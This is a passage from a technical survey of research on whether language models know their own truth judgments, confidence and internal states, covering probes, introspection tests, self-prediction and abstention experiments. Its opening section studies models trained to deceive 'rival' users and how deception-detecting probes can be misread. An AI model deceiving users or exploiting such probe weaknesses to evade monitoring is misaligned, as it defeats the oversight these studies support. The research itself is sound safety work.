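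On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Whenever the probe ranks a pair correctly for truth, it ranks that pair incorrectly for the prescribed answer, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. This matters for detecting deception. If a truth probe scores far below 0.5 on a model that has learned to deceive, the score could suggest that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, but it would also arise if the probe had been tracking the prescribed answer all along.

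Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train versions of Gemma 2 9B that always gave rivals a false answer. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same hidden states. The hidden states still contained information about the true bit, even though the probes trained only on ally trials tracked the prescribed answer.

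The mixed probe can't get the true bit from a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. But the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More importantly, the prompt contained the bit, and the probe may have read a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, which is harder to explain as copying. But that model had only been instructed to deceive, and it deceived rivals on only some of the trials.

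The ambiguity doesn't always produce a reversed score. Ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on versions of Llama and Mistral, respectively, that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit. Two probes can also agree on ally trials and disagree elsewhere. Under one prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a newly trained probe and one that Jayabahu had trained under a different prompt both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. The model's weights and hidden states were the same for both probes, so neither figure is evidence of a change in the model. Determining which reading of a probe is right requires examples in which truth and the instruction disagree.

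### When an internal state counts as a belief

Passing all these tests shows that a probe tracks truth, but leaves open whether the state it reads is something the model believes. Keeling and Street raise the same question about output probabilities. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for answering it and argue that no single one is enough. Accuracy requires the state to match the facts reasonably well. Coherence requires it to be consistent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both represented as true. Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. Use requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output.

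Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe tracks truth. In the negation experiment, the early-layer probes were almost perfect on plain statements about cities but ranked false negated statements above true ones, so the state they read fails on coherence. Coherence isn't enough either, because features other than truth can satisfy the consistency formula of Burns and colleagues. The middle-layer probes do better on negation, but their trouble with counting and arithmetic is evidence against uniformity.

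Accuracy is also an awkward standard for a measure of belief, because beliefs can be false. If someone is convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good measure of her beliefs should give "Sydney" a high score, but a probe trained on correctness labels is trained to give it a low one. In Lu's conflict cases, then, the direction that follows the model's verdict is a better candidate for belief than one that follows the answer key would be. It is still only a candidate, because Llama rejected two in three correct film answers, which doesn't look like a settled opinion about films. Herrmann and Levinstein's other standards help here, since they involve checking whether the verdict stays the same when someone rewords the question and whether it affects anything beyond a "Yes" or "No".

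The last two standards can also rank directions differently. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 8B along their truth directions, most of the specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers to factual questions relative to incorrect ones. The general direction, which does best on uniformity, lowered it. The changes were small, averaging +0.05 and −0.07 respectively. The test also favored the specific directions, because most of them came from sets of factual statements, while the general one had to cover sycophancy too.

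## Comparisons between a model and outside observers

A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct may be detecting only how long, obscure or difficult the questions are. An outside observer can judge that too, without seeing the model's activations. Researchers therefore test for privileged access by comparing predictions that use the model's states with predictions that don't.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that, without an outside observer for comparison, a model can appear to read its own hidden states when its input alone could explain the result. The paper re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who derived labels from a model's hidden states and found that the model could predict the labels of new sentences after a few examples. When the labels came from the main direction of variation in those states, a simple classifier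 predicted them at least as well as the model did, using only the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for the tokens before the first layer. Other labels came from a trained probe. When Singh and colleagues retrained that probe on shuffled data, so that its direction no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

### Two definitions of introspection

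Introspection usually means a person's way of finding out about her own mental states, and philosophers disagree about how special it is. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition for language models. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

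This definition still excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem, the account included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done that, and the text most likely imitated what human writers say about their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's positive example uses temperature, a setting that the network never receives. They told Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, which in turn affected the report, and they count this causal link as a minimal case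 of introspection. They chose the examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often such reports are accurate.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accurate self-report caused by the state it describes isn't enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and correctly reports a fever, her bodily state has caused an accurate report, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

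Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. They define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses equal or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. A model would meet the definition if it could report something about itself that an outsider could find only with a probe that uses more computation.

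One of the confidence measures described earlier counts as introspection under one definition but not the other. Suppose a model samples ten answers to a question, checks how much they agree and reports the level of agreement as its confidence. Comșa and Shanahan discuss a similar case and would accept this as introspection. Song and colleagues would not, because a third party can use the same amount of computation to sample ten answers and compare them.

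Their definition depends heavily on what the third party may use. Someone with a copy of the model could often run the same computation with the same amount of compute, so the model would have no advantage. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing a particular outsider, usually a different model that receives the same text.

### Models judging their own temperature

Song and colleagues repeated the elephant experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or simply a sentence. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Every model nearly always judged its temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, even when the actual setting was the opposite. Three of the four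 also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have judged temperature by how creative the sentence was, which depended more on the prompt than on the temperature.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. They compared a model's judgment right after writing a sentence with the judgments of other models that received the same prompt and sentence. They also gave the sentence back to the model that wrote it, as if someone else had written it. No judgments were more accurate than guessing, and the models had no advantage on their own sentences.

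This result is limited evidence against privileged access, because all the models performed at chance, so no advantage could appear. Temperature is also an unpromising test case. The software applies it after the network has computed the logits, so its only trace is in which tokens the software draws. A model could still have an advantage in principle, because a token that was improbable under its own distribution is a sign of high temperature, and other models have different distributions. The experiment gives no indication that the models used this information.

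Token probabilities are a better test because the network computes them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

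### Models predicting their own behavior

The usual way to compare a model with an outside observer comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about their own behavior in hypothetical situations. For example, a hypothetical prompt might ask for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The model has to predict the second letter of its response without first writing the response or any reasoning. If it answers "Togo" when it receives the actual prompt, the correct prediction is "o".

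Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of that Llama model's behavior. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. If the examples were the only source of information, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have done about as well as Llama or better. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Because each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap.

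The model's predictions also changed when its behavior did. The researchers trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded to other prompts. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although this training contained no hypothetical questions.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Some layers may compute the answer it would give, such as "Togo", and later layers may extract its second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, because another model can't run the same computation. But they point out that it wouldn't require the model to represent anything about its own states.

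GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the property depended on a long response, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%).

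Later comparisons disagree about whether a model can predict its own behavior better than an outside model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behavior and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history of behavior. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while an outside model with the same history reached 0.28. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behavior more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Hidden reasoning may account for some of that advantage in reasoning models, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, had it too.

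A model may be able to predict its own answer without being able to predict whether that answer is right. Simulating itself would help a model predict its errors only to the extent that its answer probabilities track correctness, as with the forecast in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory.

### Models predicting their own correctness

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the comparison to correctness. They had models answer MMLU questions in free text, and another model graded the responses using the answer key. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether a given model's response was correct, taking the probability of "yes" as the prediction, much like P(True). The predictor received only the question in one condition and both the question and the response in the other.

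| Whose answers | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Itself | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

When shown Llama's responses, Qwen predicted whether they were correct much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a model that can produce the right answer can check the response against it. The question-only condition is a fairer comparison because the predicting model has no response to check. In that condition, the two models predicted each model's correctness almost equally well.

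The accuracy figures for that condition are weak evidence, however. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so a predictor that called every answer right would score about as well as the trained ones. The AUROCs are more informative, and by that measure Qwen is slightly better than Llama at predicting Llama and better by a wider margin at predicting Qwen. Averaging over both models removes the effect of one being the better predictor overall, and self-prediction then leads by about 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models in the study. These leads are too small to be of much practical use, and without confidence intervals they could be noise.

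Fine-tuning might have damaged some self-knowledge that the original models had, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training them further. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five. It predicted whether Mistral 7B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral itself.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the past answers of eight models, including its own, to make a "generalized correctness model". It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. For Llama 3 70B, it reached 0.849, compared with 0.584 for that model's own untrained P(True). The comparison is uneven because the generalized model learned from eight models' records. But it is much smaller than Llama 3 70B, and the result shows that an outside model trained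 on past performance can predict a model's correctness better than the model's own verdicts do.

#### Confidence that models share

Outside observers do so well partly because language models find many of the same questions hard. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say before trying each problem whether they could solve it. On factual questions, the models' yes-or-no replies mostly followed a common scale of difficulty. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

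Moran and Whiting then looked at cases where one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't. If models know their own abilities, the confident one should do better. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037, and it disappeared for pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. The correlation was higher on a set of math problems, at 0.072, but the reasoning models often solved those problems before reporting that they could.

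Each reply was a single "yes" or "no" and may not capture finer differences in confidence. To reduce noise, Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku about each SQuAD question 20 times. The share of "yes" replies predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.622, while the average reply of all the models reached 0.750.

### Questions on which models disagree

If models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, a comparison over all questions may hide information that is specific to one model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with probes on three models of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether a target model had answered a question correctly, they trained a self-probe on the target's own hidden states and an external probe on those of another model that had read the same question. Both probes learned from the same labels,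 which recorded the target's correctness.

These probes, like the question-only probes described earlier, read the last token of the question, before the model answers. The researchers fitted a logistic regression at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs. They also built external probes from an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two math datasets (MATH and GSM1K), each with 1,000 to 10,000 questions.

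On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage over external probes. External probes did about as well on factual questions for Qwen and Llama, and they matched self-probes on math for all three models. Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02 on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other two models, so they may simply carry better information about questions in general.

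#### How agreement masks the signal

Ashuach and colleagues describe a hidden state as having two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part holds features of the question that any model can extract, such as its topic. The private part holds information specific to one model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. The symbol ⊕ means the hidden state combines the two.

An external model also has private information about its own correctness, which can help predict the target's correctness when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. In the experiment, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. Suppose that of 100 questions, both models get 50 right and 30 wrong, and each alone gets another 10 right. A probe without any access to the target that simply scores 1 when the external model is right and 0 when it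 is wrong would predict the target's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79 (counting ties as half).

On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the same probe always gives the wrong answer, so its AUROC is 0. Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on questions where the models disagree, using a different set for each pair of models.

The researchers trained every probe on the full range of questions and used the disagreement set only for testing. Within that set, the target is right exactly when the external model is wrong, so an external probe trained on it could learn to detect the external model's correctness and reverse the prediction. In our example, that would raise the probe's AUROC from 0 to 1, although it would still have no information from the target's hidden states.

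#### A small gap for facts and none for math

On the disagreement questions, self-probes had a statistically significant lead in all nine combinations of a target and a factual dataset. Non-linear probes gave the same result. Self-probes had no lead on math problems. A follow-up added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, both as a target and as another external source. The next table shows the follow-up's results on disagreement questions only, as the AUROC of the self-probe minus that of the best external probe.

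| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues summarize the gap for facts as about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

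(self − external) / (1 − external)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, which means the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation for the three main models gives external scores between about 0.48 and 0.56 on factual questions, and self-probe scores between 0.50 and 0.57. So even with the target's own hidden states, an observer could barely predict which of two disagreeing models was right.

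Averaging over layers makes the gap look smaller than it is at some depths. The gap was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. On factual questions, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer for the three main models. Ashuach and colleagues think the private information reflects each model's attempt to retrieve a fact from memory, which would explain both why the gap grows with depth and why there is none in math. A model's ability to name a record label depends on what it happened to learn, whereas the difficulty of a math problem may depend mostly on the problem.

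A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the hidden states for this shortened text. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance, so much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. Some of that signal is also available to outside observers, since famous names are familiar to every model, but models can also differ in which obscure names they learned about.

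#### The objection from distribution shift

Disagreement questions tend to be borderline cases rather than a random sample, and hidden states may differ on them in ways that favor self-probes even without any private information. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes lost much more of their accuracy, while the self-probes remained consistently more accurate.

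The reply is only partly convincing, because the selection of questions doesn't treat the two probes equally. As the example with 100 questions showed, any information about its own model's correctness helps an external probe on the full set but hurts its performance on the disagreement set. We would therefore expect external probes to lose more even if the target's hidden states contained nothing special, which may account for some of the gap.

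The math results answer the objection better. The researchers selected disagreement cases the same way for math and found no gap, so the selection doesn't automatically produce one. The comparison with the embedding model also helps, because that model doesn't answer questions and its probe therefore can't be misled by signals of its own correctness. Self-probes still slightly outperformed it on the full factual sets. Besides, the handicap can arise only if the external model's hidden states carry information specific to that model. Either way, some models contain private information about their correctness on factual questions, but we can't tell exactly how much the target model has from the size of the gap.

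### What follows from a gap

A positive gap shows that a model's hidden states contain information about its correctness that the outside observer in the experiment couldn't get. Like any probe result, it doesn't show that the model uses this information. Ashuach and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

Both sides of this comparison are outside observers, though one can read the target model's hidden states. Evidence of self-access would have to come from an advantage in the model's own output, as when Llama predicted the second letters of its responses better than GPT-4o could. Xiao and colleagues found almost no such advantage when they trained models to predict their own correctness. But they tested on all questions, so agreement between models could have masked a small advantage there too. Repeating the test on questions where the two models disagree would show whether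 training lets a model report the private information that probes find.

A model may have access to its own reliability even if outside observers can predict that reliability equally well. On math problems, for example, it may well use signs of difficulty to determine how long it reasons, even if every other model can detect the same signs. Outsiders can also have information that the model lacks. A second model's hidden states, for instance, helped Tan and colleagues detect self-consistent errors.

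## Interventions and the model's own reports of confidence

Researchers have altered models' internal signals and have compared the confidence that models state with readings of their probabilities and hidden states. These experiments show that some internal signals affect both the confidence a model states and whether it declines to answer. It is less clear whether the model is reporting on itself or only judging the text in its context.

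### Stated confidence compared with other signals

Verbal confidence, the confidence a model states in words or as a number, varies a lot in quality. In the trivia experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, it was close to chance for some models. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that stated probabilities and a probe ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093, because the model's stated probabilities above 0.5 were too high.

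But the probe had learned from labeled outcomes. Someone with the same labels could probably have corrected much of the error in the stated numbers by rescaling them, since their ranking was as good as the probe's. Rescaling would not have improved the ranking on questions from Al Jazeera, a source outside the probe's training data, where the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of such errors inside open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on prompts that asked only for an answer, to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts. They trained a second probe on prompts that asked only for a confidence rating, to predict that rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation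 on new questions and the second up to 85%. But the two probes' weights were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but fails to express it. The angle between the two probes is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because probes with very different weights can still give similar scores, as with Ying and colleagues' truth probes. The two probes were also trained on different prompts.

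A second comparison used the same prompt for both the high-confidence and high-accuracy directions. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

Miao and Ungar also changed the stated number directly through activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs:

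h′ = h + αv

Here v is the average hidden state when the model states high confidence minus the average when it states low confidence, and α sets the strength of the intervention. On a set of math problems, increasing α from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Mistral 7B's average stated confidence from 23% to 99%. The model only rated its confidence in these runs, so its ability to solve the problems didn't change.

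### How a model computes the number it states

A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or it could compute it while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline and a request for a confidence rating, and ended with a colon. Attention reads only earlier positions, so the hidden state at the newline can't depend on the request that follows.

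Steering the hidden state at the newline raised or lowered the model's confidence rating. This worked best in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token right after the newline had no effect. This order suggests that the model forms an estimate at the newline and later transfers it to the colon.

The newline might instead carry the content of the answer, so the researchers swapped its hidden state between questions. Replacing the newline state of a high-confidence question with that of a low-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence changed the rating much less. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the swapped state must have carried something specific to confidence.

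They then blocked attention between particular positions. When the colon could not attend to the question and answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than with a control. When it could not attend to the newline, that token changed in about 21% of cases. The newline effect appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, the information may have reached the colon through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

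The estimate at the newline reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38%. But stated confidence was no more accurate than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

These interventions are good evidence that a model's rating can depend on a state it formed before anyone asked for a rating. They don't show that the state is about the model. The hidden state at the newline depends only on the preceding text, so it would be the same if a person had typed the same answer there. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which doesn't require a record of how the model arrived at it. In fact, interventions at the position that produces the first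 word of the answer had no effect on the rating.

### From confidence to declining a question

A more practical test is whether internal signals affect what a model does. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found signals that influence whether a model answers questions about particular people, films, songs and cities. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can often identify what activates one of these directions.

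The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for directions that were active on one group and not the other. A known-entity direction was active on LeBron James, and an unknown-entity direction was active on Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, and on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

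In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, increasing the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Increasing the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown but reduced refusals only slightly overall. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states.

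The directions came from the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal. Familiarity is only a rough guide to correctness, because a model can recognize a famous player and still give the wrong birth year.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, later studied confidence in the answer itself. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled with a temperature to improve calibration. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

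Confidence from the first run predicted whether the model abstained in the second much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B between low and high confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme, and was 28.2% without steering. The swing is this large partly because they made the steering vector by contrasting questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which the two were about equally probable. The vector therefore contained a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence,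 but it counted the falling probability of the abstain option as part of that shift, and that probability is almost the same thing as the outcome being explained, abstention.

In the last phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold T. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose and less often when its earlier confidence was high. The researchers summarized its behavior by the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

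T₅₀ ≈ −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence

At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would still have answered at any threshold below 80%. So GPT-4o used its confidence but was much more cautious than the instruction required. Gemma hardly ever abstained with the same prompt. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

Stated confidence and probability-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the other. This suggests that the decision to abstain depends on more than one signal. Kumaran and colleagues found no other information about correctness in Gemma's hidden states that helped predict abstention. Gemma appeared to abstain based on its confidence, even when that confidence was wrong.

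### What a rating question measures

Asking for a number can also change the state it is supposed to describe. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this with wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity rather than confidence. They trained a probe for each state by telling a model to act happy or sad, bored or interested, and so on. They then read the probes during 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, and asked the model at every turn to rate the state from 0 to 9.

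The ratings hardly varied with the probe scores taken before the question. When a probe score was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher on average, depending on the state. For probe scores taken just after the question, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher. The question changed the probe scores by about three standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous reply.

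Steering along the probe directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings did depend on these directions. But a rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. In larger models, the link between the ratings and the earlier state was no stronger and no more specific.

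Because the probes were trained on role-play, they may measure a style of writing more than a lasting state, and there could be good reason for a rating not to reflect that style. The results also don't carry over directly to confidence in an answer. In the experiments on verbal confidence, swapping hidden states from before the request did change the rating. But *Don't Ask* shows that if researchers read a probe only after the question, a close match with the model's reply may be weak evidence of the model's state beforehand.

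### Concept injection and four criteria for introspection

Researchers have no independent record of the internal states that most self-reports describe. Concept injection avoids this problem by creating the state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations that Claude models produce for a concept, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

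In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that they may invent other details of their reports.

Lindsey requires a report to meet four criteria before it counts as evidence of introspective awareness:

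1. **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state must be true.
2. **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model can correctly call itself a transformer because its training data included that fact, without examining anything.
3. **Internality.** The influence must not pass through text the model has already written. A model that rereads its own hesitant reply and concludes that it was unsure fails this test.
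4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. If an injected vector for "love" simply makes that word likely, the reply "I am thinking about love" can be true without any such representation.

Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown the fourth criterion directly. The evidence for it is indirect and depends on how the question is asked. A vector for "love" may push a model to write "love", but there is no obvious way for it to make the model answer "yes" when asked about an unusual thought, unless another part of the network detects something unusual.

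In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for that word into Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to accept it as intentional. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text.

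The interventions on verbal confidence support two of these criteria, grounding and internality, because changing a hidden state changed the rating without changing the text. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, and the fourth criterion remains open for verbal confidence too.

### Biofeedback and the input-only reply

Ji-An and colleagues used a different design, called neurofeedback after the training in which people see live readings of their own heart rate or brain activity. As Singh and colleagues describe it, researchers run a model on short sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and multiply each hidden state by a fixed direction to get a score. They sort the scores into two groups and put sentences with their group labels into a new prompt. If the model can label further sentences correctly, it might be monitoring its own activations.

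The labels may also be predictable from the sentences alone. If the direction separates kind acts from cruel ones, a model only has to judge the act to predict the label. This would explain why a classifier given only the input could match the model in the re-test described earlier.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict whether their hidden states favored a remembered fact or a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of the remembered fact with 48% accuracy, while a classifier given only the names of two entities reached 57%. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model was given 30. The result shows that the names could serve as a shortcut, but not that the model used them that way.

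The researchers also tested concept injection in open models. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. This was not clearly a mistake, because neither choice covered an altered prompt.

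In a version with three choices, Llama performed near chance, and Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither reliably distinguished altered prompts from altered activations. Singh and colleagues infer that success in the original task may come from a general ability to detect anything unusual. They did not test the Claude models Lindsey studied, whose activations outside researchers can't alter.

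### Whether introspection needs a second-order process

Singh and colleagues accept that introspection requires privileged access but argue that this is not enough, so even perfect controls for the input would not satisfy them. Every computation in a language model uses hidden states. When a model classifies a film review as positive or negative, for example, it uses hidden states that represent the review's tone, and nobody calls this introspection. Defining a task's labels by measuring hidden states therefore doesn't make the task introspective.

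On this view, introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process, a computation that takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. This process should be separable from the first-order one and fail in its own way. If only the second-order process failed, the model could still give the right answer but with badly calibrated confidence, whereas a first-order failure gives a wrong answer. Behavior alone can't establish this separation, so researchers need evidence about the mechanism.

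Kumaran and colleagues also call verbal confidence second-order, but in the weaker sense that it draws on signals partly independent of those that produced the answer. A model could meet this standard by judging whether its answer fits the question, just as it would judge someone else's answer. The stronger standard requires a representation of the model's own computation, which the experiments at the newline did not identify.

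The requirement may be too strict for questions about reliability. If a model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong, the user benefits equally whichever process is responsible. But the distinction matters for treating the model's statement as testimony about its own workings, because an assessment of the question could stay the same when something inside the model goes wrong.

### Evidence for an internal detection mechanism

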